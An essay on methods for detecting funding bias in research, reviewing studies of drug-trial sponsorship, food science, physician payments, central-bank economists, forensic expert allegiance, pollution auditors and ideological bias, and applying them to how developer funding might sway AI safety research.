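In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials of the same pair of drugs. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next 15 years funded trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All of these trials were randomised and double-blind and measured the same standard outcomes.

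Oostrom gathered such cases from two large reviews of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials. Her main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment). She counts an arm as sponsored if the company that makes or markets its drug funded the trial, had an affiliated author, supplied the data through its website, or appeared in the acknowledgements or conflict-of-interest statements. For antidepressants, she measures efficacy as the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks.

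Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo show how the method works.

| Trials of paroxetine against placebo | Responded to paroxetine | Responded to placebo | Advantage of paroxetine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker sponsored the trial | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker did not sponsor it | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect is 14 points, the difference between paroxetine's advantage over placebo in the sponsored trials and its advantage in the other trials. Comparing only the responses to paroxetine would have given 22 points, but patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, by 8 points. Perhaps patients in those trials were more likely to recover anyway, or the assessors were more generous. Subtracting the placebo response removes whatever raised both arms equally.

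The 14-point difference is weak evidence about paroxetine itself. It compares 29 sponsored arms with only one unsponsored arm, so a single odd trial could have produced all of it. The case for a sponsorship effect comes from the pattern across many drugs. Sponsored drugs did better in four of the five comparisons with a placebo, in 18 of 25 comparisons between two antidepressants, and in 9 of 12 between two antipsychotics.

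To combine all these comparisons, Oostrom estimates an equation for the efficacy y of arm i in trial j:

y = α + β × Sponsor + γX + G + ε

Sponsor is 1 if the drug's company was involved and 0 if not. X covers the publication period and the rating scale, and ε is the unexplained remainder. G is a separate constant for each drug within each pair, so the equation compares a trial of Effexor against Prozac only with other trials of the same two drugs. β is the average advantage associated with sponsorship. She measures efficacy relative to the placebo or, if there was none, the least effective arm, and expresses it in standard deviations so that results from different scales can be combined.

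Her estimate of β is 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. The average arm beat its placebo or least effective rival by 0.35 standard deviations, so the sponsorship effect is about 49% of the average advantage. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, on a base of 39%. It was 10 points more likely to show a statistically significant improvement, on a base of 24%.

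The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It falls to 0.10 either when larger trials get more weight or when trials from before 1991 are excluded. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Oostrom's results give some reason to doubt that the effect of sponsorship arises simply because companies run better trials than universities do, and better trials are better at showing that a good drug works. In pairs where every trial had industry money and only the identity of the company varied, the effect was 0.25 on a base of 0.30. In pairs that included at least one trial without a sponsor, it was 0.16 on a base of 0.41. If better trials were the whole explanation, the effect should be smaller when companies are compared with one another. It was larger, as one would expect if each company's trials favoured its own drug.

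Timing could also bias the comparison. Within a pair, sponsored trials ran about four years earlier on average. A drug may win approval partly because its first trials were lucky, and later trials, which have less company funding, will then look disappointing even if nobody did anything wrong. Oostrom therefore controlled for the order of the trials, which reduced the effect from 0.17 to 0.16, and for the number of years since approval, which reduced it to 0.14. Among trials published after approval, it was 0.15. Luck before approval may therefore account for some of the effect, but probably not much.

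She also looked for signs that sponsors had designed their trials to favor their drugs. When she controlled for dose, trial length, number of patients, age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate, the effect was still 0.16. She then used the features of each trial to predict how well its drug would do. Those features explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could explain much more. Her data also lack some features that a sponsor might control, such as how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

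Companies did gain another advantage by choosing which drugs to compare. Oostrom found that they tend to test more effective drugs than governments and academics do, and to test a given drug against less effective ones. When a drug's maker sponsored the trial, the comparison drugs were on average 0.13 standard deviations less effective. This difference vanished, as it should, once she compared only trials of the same pair of drugs. Her estimate of 0.17 therefore excludes the advantage of a weaker comparison drug, while an odds ratio like Lexchin's includes it.

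### Trials that never reached a journal

Most of what remains seems to be result filtering. Lexchin and colleagues had already found that company-funded research was less likely to be published, but the studies behind that finding had not tested whether the missing results were the unfavorable ones. Oostrom could test this because the reviews she used included 77 unpublished trials obtained from regulators, registries and companies. Sponsored and unsponsored arms were published equally often, about 85% of the time, but publication depended more on the result for sponsored arms. An extra standard deviation of relative efficacy went with a 15-point higher chance of publication for sponsored arms, compared with 3 points for unsponsored arms, which is not distinguishable from zero.

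How much of the sponsorship effect filtering explains depends on how many trials are missing. Oostrom tried three assumptions:

- If the 77 unpublished trials are the only ones missing, adding them reduces the effect by 20%.
- If each of the 77 stands for four such trials, the effect falls by about 50%.
- If the whole sample, published and unpublished, is only a quarter of the trials that took place, and the rest resemble the 77, the effect falls by about 90%.

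Oostrom took the figure of a quarter from a public registry. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, her sample had results for only 23%. The claim that filtering explains most of the effect therefore rests on trials whose results nobody has seen. Some may have been abandoned for mundane reasons, such as too few patients, and they need not resemble the 77 that turned up. Oostrom calls the exercise back-of-the-envelope and warns that the margins of error are large. She has firm evidence that favourable results helped sponsored trials get published much more than they helped other trials, and that the trials she could add back account for a fifth of the effect.

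Among published trials that had not been registered in advance, sponsorship was associated with an advantage of 0.18 standard deviations. Among unpublished trials, it was associated with a disadvantage of about the same size, which shows that a good number of sponsored trials came out badly for the sponsor. If sponsors had got favorable results mainly by influencing how investigators ran trials, one might expect the drugs to look good in the unpublished trials too. But this pattern doesn't rule out such influence, since a company that biased all its trials and then withheld the worst could produce it too.

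If filtering is the main channel, the sponsorship effect should shrink when results become harder to hide. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require pre-registration, publishing a trial only if researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling patients. Oostrom estimates a sponsorship effect of 0.22 up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards, a statistically significant drop. Registered trials showed no sponsorship effect, compared with 0.19 for the others, but that difference is significant only at the 10% level and only 12% of the sample was registered.

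She does not credit the whole decline to registration, because in the same years a 2007 US law required the reporting of results, and journals and companies were growing more open. Filtering also continues, since only about a quarter of registered trials report results.

Lexchin, who co-wrote the 2012 Cochrane review, was much more pessimistic. Discussing the review and reforms that included registries, he told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that a decade of changes had made no difference. He and Oostrom could both be right, because they measured different gaps. A registry makes it harder for a company to hide a trial that its drug lost, but the company can still register a trial against a weak comparator, and the result will count towards the raw gap that Cochrane measures.

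### The question is fixed but the people are not

Oostrom's estimate of 0.17, which she describes as the causal effect of sponsorship, combines any steering with other effects of changing the sponsor. She asks how a drug's published efficacy would change if someone else sponsored the trial. A different sponsor might bring different investigators and make different decisions about what to publish, and the effects of both would be included in the estimate.

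Selection of people therefore remains possible. Companies do not choose their investigators at random, and Oostrom's comparisons hold the drugs constant but not the doctors. Blinding limits what a friendly investigator can do, because someone who cannot tell the drugs apart cannot favour one over the other. But a company could still choose investigators whose patients suit its drug, or who do not insist on publishing. In the second case, filtering would remove the unwanted results, but selection would have made that easy. Comparisons between rival companies do not rule out selection either, since each company picks its own investigators.

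The division of labour in drug trials also limits how far the finding applies to AI safety. A drug company often designs the trial, employs some of the authors and holds the data, so it can withhold a result on its own. An academic with a safety grant may have full rights to publish. If so, result filtering should matter less than in medicine, and selection and steering would account for more of any funding effect. The medical finding applies more closely where a developer controls the data or the right to publish.

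### A drug pair for AI safety

The nearest equivalent to a drug pair in AI safety would be two teams with different funders that evaluate the same models on the same test. Suppose developers A and B each fund a team to attack both companies' models with the same kinds of harmful request. A's team finds that A's model refuses 90% of them and B's refuses 80%, a 10-point advantage for A. B's team finds 84% for A's model and 86% for B's, a 2-point disadvantage for A. The sponsorship effect is the difference between these two results, 12 points. If B's team is better at breaking models, it will lower both refusal rates, and subtracting one model's rate from the other's will remove much of that difference between the teams, as the placebo did in the paroxetine trials.

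The subtraction works only if the two teams run the same test. They would need equal access to the same versions of the models, the same number of attempts and the same rule for what counts as a refusal. If A lets only its own team see the inner workings of its model, that team may find more flaws in it than B's team can, and A's money will appear to make researchers harsher. Both teams would also have to finish before the developers replaced the models.

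Testers could in principle be blinded by hiding the models' names behind a common interface, though an experienced tester might recognise a model by its style. Filtering would be harder to study. Oostrom could estimate how many trials were missing because a registry listed trials that had started, and someone would have to keep a similar list of safety evaluations.

Much safety research would not fit this design. A grant for a new theory of how models form goals, or for a new method of training them, has no obvious counterpart that addresses the same question with a different funder. Even where a good pair exists, a gap of 12 points could mean that A's money made its team more lenient or that A hired a team that was already lenient. To tell these apart, one would want to see what the same people found when A was not paying them.

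## Comparing the same researcher with and without funding

A within-researcher comparison measures the difference between the findings of a person's funded and unfunded studies, so any view the person holds throughout cancels out. Suppose a researcher has always thought well of a developer's methods and finds in its favour in 80% of her studies, whoever pays. The developer may well fund her for that reason, but the difference between her funded and unfunded studies will still be zero.

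With many researchers and topics, the subtraction becomes a regression:

Y = β × F + R + T + ε

Each observation is one study, Y is its finding, F marks company funding and ε is again the remainder. R is a separate constant for each researcher, which removes the effect of any lasting outlook, skill or habit, such as always using a strict threshold for harm. T is a separate constant for each topic, included because some topics give favourable results whoever studies them. Without T, a company could raise β by funding only those topics. With both constants included, β measures the average difference between a researcher's funded and unfunded studies, after allowing for topic.

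In the example of the hundred researchers, suppose that everyone the developer funds also does unfunded work. In case A, where the developer picks friendly researchers and changes nobody's views, β is zero despite the 30-point gap between funded and unfunded findings. In case B, where money sways the sceptics, β is 30 points. But β is also positive in case C, where nobody's views change and three quarters of the grantees' unfavourable findings go unpublished. A friendly researcher's published findings are 80% favourable without funding and 94% with it, and a sceptic's are 20% and 50%, so the average difference is 22 points. A positive β therefore points to steering or to result filtering, and telling them apart requires information about the unpublished studies.

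### Authors who wrote about grain with and without industry money

Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, applied this method to research on whole grains. She used papers published after 2007, because few earlier ones disclosed their funding. Industry funded only a small share of them, from 13% for oats to 3% for rice and less for some minor grains. She therefore included every industry-funded abstract and a tenth of the others (all of them for oats), then weighted the sample to correct for the uneven sampling.

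Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each abstract as positive for health (+1), neutral (0), negative (−1) or unrelated to health. They earned 15 cents per abstract, plus a 15-cent bonus for accuracy. The workers were not nutritionists, and some abstracts made sense only to someone who knew, for example, that lower cholesterol is good. Any resulting mistakes would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it unless they happened more often with funded papers.

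Among papers on the same grain and topic, industry-funded abstracts scored 0.083 higher after adjusting for year of publication. Rao divided this by 2, the length of the scale, and reported that industry-funded research was 4.1% more positive. The version published in 2022 gives 3.2%. These percentages may make the difference sound smaller than it is, because the average unfunded paper on grains other than oats scored only 0.13. In a simpler model of whether a worker rated the abstract positive, industry funding added six to eight percentage points.

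Nearly all of the difference came from corn, rice and wheat, where funded abstracts scored 0.16 to 0.19 higher, or 8% to 9.5% of the scale. Rao describes these as the grains with the heaviest industry funding, and they do have the most funded papers. But her counts imply about 145 funded papers for barley, almost as many as for rice, and barley showed no effect. Oats had the largest share of funded papers and also showed no effect. The raw gap for oats was 0.088, but it nearly vanished once Rao treated abstracts unrelated to health separately. Funded oat papers seem to have scored higher mainly because more of them were about health.

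Rao also tested whether companies choose promising topics. She treated each keyword as a topic and used the ratings of unfunded papers to judge how promising it was. Companies were no more likely to work on topics with positive ratings than on topics with negative ones, though they were 2% less likely to work on topics unrelated to health. This is only weak evidence against companies selecting topics, because one keyword covers many questions and a company could pick the promising ones. The test also doesn't show whether companies pick sympathetic researchers.

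To address that, Rao looked at authors who had written on the same topic both with and without industry money. She found 318 of them, with 529 abstracts in all. In the working paper, their industry-funded abstracts scored 0.072 higher, or 3.6% of the scale, with a t-statistic of 1.25. That implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.19. The interval includes zero, which we would expect if the whole difference came from companies picking sympathetic authors. It also includes 0.083, which we would expect if picking authors played no part. Rao's introduction presents the main result as holding up in this test, but the test is too imprecise to support either explanation over the other. (Rao does acknowledge later that the result is no longer statistically significant and that chance did not decide which papers got industry money.)

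For corn, rice and wheat alone, the same test gave 0.240, or 12% of the scale, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.43. This statistically significant result is the best evidence in the study that something other than the selection of people was at work. However, Rao had already seen that these three grains showed the largest differences, and an estimate from the groups that looked most extreme tends to be too high. Since the average for all grains together was 0.072, the same authors were probably no more favourable with industry money than without it on the remaining grains.

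Even a firm estimate would not show what the money had done. Rao had access only to published papers, so she could not rule out filtering. Industry-funded abstracts mentioned randomised designs more often, which suggests that some of the money paid for better experiments. They were also about 14 words longer. In one pair of papers by the same author on the same topic, the funded abstract had an extra sentence on how to reduce health hazards. A sentence like that could raise a paper's rating without any change in its data. The same could happen if a grantee of an AI developer ended an abstract with a line about how useful a safeguard would be in practice. But Rao's raters could apply one standard to every paper, whether a food is good for you, and AI safety has no standard that would work as well across papers.

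### Doctors before and after a payment

Prescribing records allow a much more precise comparison, because doctors make the same kind of decision many times a year. In *Nothing for Something*, Carey, Daly and Li (2024) studied more than 20,000 doctors who gave cancer drugs to patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They matched claims from 2014 to 2018 with the payments that drug companies must report by law. Nearly all the payments were meals that accompanied a visit from a sales representative, and 90% were worth less than $35.

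Drug companies target doctors who already prescribe a lot, so a comparison of paid and unpaid doctors would mix selection with steering. Carey and colleagues cite a review of 36 studies, more than half of which ignored this problem. They compared each doctor's use of a drug after a payment with that doctor's use just before it. Spending on the drug rose by 4% over the following twelve months. The rise began in the month of the payment and faded within a year.

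This comes much closer to separating the explanations than Rao's test. A doctor's lasting preference for the drug cancels out in the comparison, and a gradual change of mind would not usually begin in the same month as a meal. Filtering cannot explain the result either, because the claims cover a random fifth of patients, regardless of which results the company would have preferred. However, a representative might time visits for when a doctor has a suitable patient, or a doctor with such a patient might ask for a visit.

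The study cannot separate the effect of the meal from the effect of what the representative said during it. If doctors had learned something useful, their patients might have lived longer, but Carey and colleagues found no improvement in mortality and could rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points. So the change in prescribing does not look like an improvement.

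The study supports the claim that small payments, together with company contact, can change the behavior of professionals who would not otherwise have changed it. The 4% figure does not obviously apply to AI safety. Unlike doctors, who can change a prescription without defending the change in print, researchers have to persuade reviewers. But a grant that pays someone's salary for six months is a much larger inducement than a meal.

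### Economists who judge their own bank's policy

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE), a policy in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. Some of the studies were by economists employed by central banks, whose position is closer to that of staff at an AI developer. Every paper with a central bank author that assessed statistical significance found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers.

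Although the study by Fabo and colleagues considers careers, its main comparison is between two groups of people, and it does not compare the same economists' findings inside and outside a central bank. Economists who believe in the policies it examines may prefer to work at central banks. Fabo and colleagues say they have no evidence for or against this explanation.

Fabo and colleagues followed some authors after publication. Among 27 central bank economists with a recorded career change within five years, those who had reported larger effects of QE on output had better career outcomes. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with an improvement of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. If economists expect this, they have a reason to report larger effects, which would be steering. But the same pattern would appear if banks promoted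 economists who sincerely believed QE had large effects and had not changed their findings to please the bank. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis included authors with no recorded career change, though some of those records may have been out of date.

Fabo and colleagues also ran a test that does hold the authors fixed, using papers that estimate the effects of QE in several economies. They found no evidence that authors judged their own bank's programme more favourably than the others in the same paper. But the average paper covered only 1.26 economies, so few papers could contribute and the test could easily have missed a real bias.

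Researchers at the German Bundesbank, whose leaders opposed QE, reported smaller effects on output than academics did. This does not fit the idea that all central bankers share a faith in intervention. But the evidence comes from two papers, and economists sceptical of QE may have preferred to work there.

Filtering could account for some of the gap as well. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey by Fabo and colleagues, 18 said they at least sometimes refuse to release a paper because its results are not robust or not significant. If the banks in the main study did the same, their published papers would contain more significant effects even if nobody had altered an estimate. (The overlap between the two groups of banks is modest.)

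Economists also dispute how robust the gap is. Weale and Wieladek, in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2024), used methods that are less sensitive to extreme estimates and found no statistically significant results. Fabo and colleagues replied in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence* that most of the extreme estimates come from influential papers in respectable journals, and they see no reason to give these less weight. Even a robust gap would not show whether selection or steering produced it. It would be more informative to compare the estimates of the same economists before and after they moved between universities and central banks.

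### How the same person can still mislead us

The researcher constant R removes only what stays the same about a person. Suppose a sceptic is gradually being persuaded of a developer's approach, and her rate of favourable findings would rise from 20% to 80% over three years with or without a grant. If the developer notices and funds her halfway through, it will appear to have changed her mind. Any studies she published before the grant may show the trend if there are several, but many researchers will have published only one or two.

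Findings can also cause a researcher to lose funding. The cardiologist Robert Winkle lost his industry contracts because of his findings. If the papers he wrote afterwards were harsher than his earlier, funded ones, comparing them would wrongly suggest that the money had caused the difference.

Selective renewal can also push the estimate the other way. In the earlier example, where the developer puts no pressure on anyone, it drops on average 2 friendly researchers and 8 sceptics after their first study. If everyone then does a second study, only those ten will have both funded and unfunded work. The developer dropped them because their funded studies were unfavourable, but 32% of their unfunded studies will be favourable. The comparison would suggest that funding had lowered their rate of favourable results by 32 percentage points, when it had no effect. A developer that picks people because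 of one lucky favourable study creates the same error, since their next study will on average be less favourable. Either practice could mask the effect of real steering.

Influence may also carry over into unfunded work. Suppose a grant raises a sceptic's rate of favourable results from 20% to 80%, and the rate stays there after the money runs out. The true effect is 60 points. If half of her unfunded studies came before the grant and half after, they will be 50% favourable on average, and the estimate will be 30 points. If all of them came after, the estimate will be zero. Rao's author test pools unfunded papers from before and after, so it could underestimate the effect in this way. In Carey and colleagues' study the effect faded within a year, but a researcher who has built a career on a funder's methods, or hopes for another grant, may stay influenced for much longer.

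Using only work from before a researcher's first grant as the baseline can hide steering, because the researcher may already have adjusted that work in the hope of funding. The adjustment is then present both before and after the grant, so the comparison cancels it out as it would a lifelong opinion. A baseline from before the developer offered money to anyone avoids this problem. In AI safety, however, that baseline would often have to come from research on older models, whose safeguards may really have been worse, so a more favourable finding later on need not have anything to do with funding.

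Funding records can also make the comparison less reliable. If an author doesn't disclose a company's support, a funded paper will count as unfunded, which usually makes the difference between funded and unfunded papers look smaller. Even an accurate disclosure may mislead if a company's grant pays for equipment or assistants that the researcher also uses in her other projects.

β describes only researchers who have worked both with and without a developer's money. It leaves out critics who would never take the money and researchers who have never worked without it. The critics might be the hardest to sway, or they might refuse the money because they fear it would sway them. The researchers who have always had the money might include those it has influenced most.

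Counting only researchers with both funded and unfunded work also makes samples small. Suppose researchers have favourable rates of 80% or 20%, as in the example, and each has one funded and one unfunded study. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of funding, the comparison would need about 1,000 researchers if the effect were five points, and fewer than 40 if it were 30 points, as in case B.

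## Experiments that assign the paying side or fix the data

If researchers are assigned to funders at random, a gradual change of mind or a well-timed grant can't be mistaken for an effect of the money. The experiment closest to this ideal concerns convicted sex offenders in the United States. Some states can confine an offender after his prison sentence ends if a court finds him too dangerous to release, and each side may hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess him.

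The field studies of opposing experts could not exclude selection. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out that prosecutors and defence attorneys deliberately look for experts they have reason to think will support their side. Suppose half of all experts would give an offender 27 points on a risk scale, whichever side hired them, and the other half would give him 23. If prosecutors hire only the high scorers and defence lawyers only the low scorers, a four-point gap will appear in court even though neither side changed any expert's score. If experts are instead assigned to sides at random, each side gets about half of each kind, and both average about 25. Any gap too large to be chance must then come from working for one side or the other.

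Experts also self-select, since one who dislikes working for the defence can turn down such work. One aim in the experimenters' grant abstract, reproduced by Grantome, is to find out whether allegiance appears when evaluators do not get to choose their side.

### The same offenders scored for two sides

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files. Some believed they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

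The deception began with an offer of free training in two risk-assessment instruments, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. In return, the experts would come back and score files for an out-of-state "justice system" at $100 a file. The training drew 118 people, and 108 of them returned three weeks later. A lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and gave each a 15-minute talk to match. The case was invented, but the files described real past offenders, and a research grant paid for the scoring. The experts learned which side they were on only after they returned, so the ten who dropped out cannot have left because of it. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that four of the experts saw through the story and that the researchers discarded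 their data.

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires more judgement than the Static-99R. Its scorers must decide, for example, whether a person is glib or superficially charming, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts in the file, such as the offender's age and past convictions. PCL-R totals run from 0 to 40, and evaluators usually treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of danger. Both instruments have a reputation for objectivity. In research settings, two experts who score the same person on the PCL-R come within two points of each other 92% of the time, according to Pacific Standard.

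On each of the three main cases, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect size was d = 0.85, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, this means the average prosecution expert scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. Some experts also scored a fourth offender, very low in psychopathy, whose case left less room to disagree. Static-99R scores differed in the same direction but by less, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

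The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate a courtroom. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. His figure assumes that experts score the PCL-R as consistently as they are reputed to, but these experts seem to have been less consistent, whichever side they thought was paying. The three-point difference between the two sides' average scores and the d of 0.85 imply a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With that much spread and no allegiance, about 11% of pairs would still show such a gap. With the three-point difference, about 27% would, which is close to the observed 29%. So allegiance probably more than doubled the number of these gaps.

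### What the lawyer's talk can and cannot explain

In the notation of the hundred researchers, random assignment makes the selection term zero on average, so the remaining gap is steering. It is not quite the steering defined in the formula, because the experiment had no group of experts who worked for neither side. The three-point gap is between prosecution and defence experts, and either group or both may have moved, prosecution experts up and defence experts down.

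A grant from an AI developer usually pushes in only one direction, so the distance from a neutral score would be more useful than the gap between the two sides. If both sides pushed equally hard, this distance would be half the gap, or at most about 0.43 standard deviations. If half of neutral researchers would judge a safeguard good enough, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 66%, a steering effect of 16 points, which is about half the size of the one in case B. This calculation only puts the forensic result into the terms of the example and is not an estimate for AI safety.

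Both groups earned the same fee, so the amount of money cannot explain the difference between them. The lawyer's talk might explain it, because it gave each group a different view of the case. As in the study by Carey and colleagues, which could not separate the effect of the drug company's meal from the effect of what the sales representative said over it, the possible causes are hard to separate here. Loyalty to a new team, a wish to please the client and persuasion would all produce the same scores. Eleven years later, Short (2024) still describes the mechanisms as unclear in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*.

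The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed biased scoring. It is hard to say which ones did, because each expert worked for only one side and nobody knows how they would have scored for the other. A three-point gap could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a minority shifted a lot.

The result shows that allegiance can arise without selection, but a real trial may have both. The experts' experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders did not predict the differences in scores, which suggests that a lawyer would gain little by asking about them. However, a lawyer could learn more from an expert's past scores than from a questionnaire.

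Afterwards the researchers sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. When asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, people in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. Murrie and Boccaccini call this a "blind spot", since the experts knew about allegiance but doubted that it applied to them. A grantee's sincere statement that funding has not influenced her is therefore weak evidence, because a steered researcher could sincerely say the same.

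### When the evidence leaves room

In another experiment, published in 2016, Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts on the suggestibility of witnesses to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated sexual abuse case. They randomly assigned whether the request came from the prosecution or the defence, and whether the interview was sound or full of questioning that can lead a child to give wrong answers. Allegiance appeared when the evidence was not blatantly flawed, contrary to the headline of Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*.

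When the interview was bad, experts on both sides concentrated on its faults. When it was sound, those working for the prosecution planned to say more about its strengths, and those working for the defence planned to put relatively more weight on its weaknesses. Raters who did not know which side each expert was working for could see the difference. But the side had no significant effect on how accurate the experts thought the child was or how good they thought the interview was.

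If AI safety researchers behave the same way, a developer's grantees might report the same measurements as everyone else but give the encouraging ones more space in the abstract. A study would miss this if it compared only measurements, and would exaggerate it if it compared only abstracts.

McAuliff and Arter also found evidence of selection. Experts were generally very willing to testify, but more so when the evidence suited the side that had asked them. The experimenters had assigned the sides at random, but if the experts could have turned the work down, their choices would have begun to undo that assignment. A researcher might likewise accept a grant to study a safeguard she expects to hold up and decline one to study a safeguard she expects to fail. Her agreement with the developer would then depend on the project as well as on her general opinion of the company.

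The weaker effect on the Static-99R suggests that fixed scoring rules limit steering, but experts still have discretion over the rest of a report. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey in which Caroline Chevalier and colleagues asked 109 experts how they present Static-99R results. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that convey the lowest possible risk. Selection could explain this entirely, because the experts already had a usual side when they were surveyed. Still, the survey shows that judgement can affect how experts report a score even after a rule has fixed it. Similarly, two AI safety researchers can agree that a model refused 90% of harmful requests on a benchmark and disagree about whether that is reassuring.

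### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a stronger reason to please the client than the experts who met the lawyer, who had only a few files to score. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator required many industrial plants to submit pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system in a two-year experiment that randomly assigned 473 plants to either the new rules or the old ones.

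The new rules changed several things together:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick its own.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to measure some of the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, whereas the engineers found from their own measurements that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by reducing their pollution.

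Because the plants were divided at random, the whole package almost certainly caused the improvement, but how much each part contributed is unknown. Random assignment of auditors alone stops plants from seeking out lenient auditors, which is selection, and stops auditors from fearing that an honest report will lose them the client, which is a source of steering. Central payment removes a direct financial tie to the plant. The repeat measurements could have improved honesty even if plants had gone on choosing and paying their auditors, because an auditor who invents a reading now risks exposure. The bonus for accuracy cannot explain improvements in the first year, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, since auditors and plants were also getting used to the new system.

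Many of the audit firms worked under both sets of rules, so most of the 80% fall probably reflects a change in behaviour rather than a lasting difference between honest and dishonest firms. That counts against selection as the main explanation, but it doesn't show which incentive changed the behaviour. To find out, an experiment would have to vary choice, payment and checking separately. Testing every combination would split the plants into eight groups of about 59.

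An audit reading also has a correct value, which an engineer can go back and measure. The engineers could therefore tell an honest favourable report from a false one, which is not possible in the forensic experiment or in most studies of drug funding. Few conclusions in AI safety allow such a check. Researchers can repeat the measurement behind a reported rate of successful attacks on a particular model, as long as the developer keeps that model available, but they cannot check in this way a judgement that a training method will remain safe in much more capable systems.

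### Do prior views predict findings?

A funder can get the findings it wants by picking people for their opinions only if opinions predict findings, as they do among the hundred researchers. An experiment can test this without a funder by giving researchers with different opinions the same data.

The data for the best-known test came from a project that Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke began in 2018. They recruited 158 researchers in 71 teams to examine whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and unemployment benefits. Before the analysis, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. All teams then reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries, which had found no effect, and extended it as they thought best, producing 1,253 statistical models in total.

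The estimates varied widely. At the 10th percentile of the estimates, a rise of one percentage point in the immigrant share of the population reduced support for the programmes by 7.1 points. At the 90th percentile, it increased support by 5.2 points. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain these differences.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members strongly favoured relaxed laws. Few researchers wanted tougher laws, so one such member was generally enough for a team to be classed as anti-immigration. The estimates below are in percentage points of support. The referee scores come from other participants, who judged descriptions of the models without knowing whose models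 they were or what results they had produced.

| Team | Number of teams | Raw average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average referee score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +1.4 | +2.7 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −1.9 | −5.7 | +0.03 |

The raw difference between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams was 3.3 points. After adjustment, it was 8.5 points, with a standard error of 3.1, or about two thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Most of the increase came from controls for academic discipline, which Borjas and Breznau included because discipline may influence a researcher's politics and methods.

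They attribute the disagreement with the original study to what each analysis held constant. The original controlled for the choices each team made in building its models. If a researcher's politics affects her findings through those choices, controlling for them removes the effect under study. Suppose friendly researchers reach favourable findings because they use a strict threshold for harm. Comparing friendly and sceptical researchers who use the same threshold would then show no difference, although a developer could still gain by hiring friendly ones.

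The five choices that appeared to matter most were whether to combine attitudes to several programmes into one score, whether to count immigrants already in a country or new arrivals, whether to use a multilevel model, whether to include every country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each of the 58 combinations that teams had used, and found that differences in these averages accounted for 68% of the gap. This figure may be too high, because if only one team used a combination, its average is that team's own result and is not independent evidence that the method produced the finding.

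### Four teams and eighty estimates

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but dispute Borjas and Breznau's conclusion. They say a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Once they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also object to how Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the models. When they used the original study's methods, the effect was again indistinguishable from zero.

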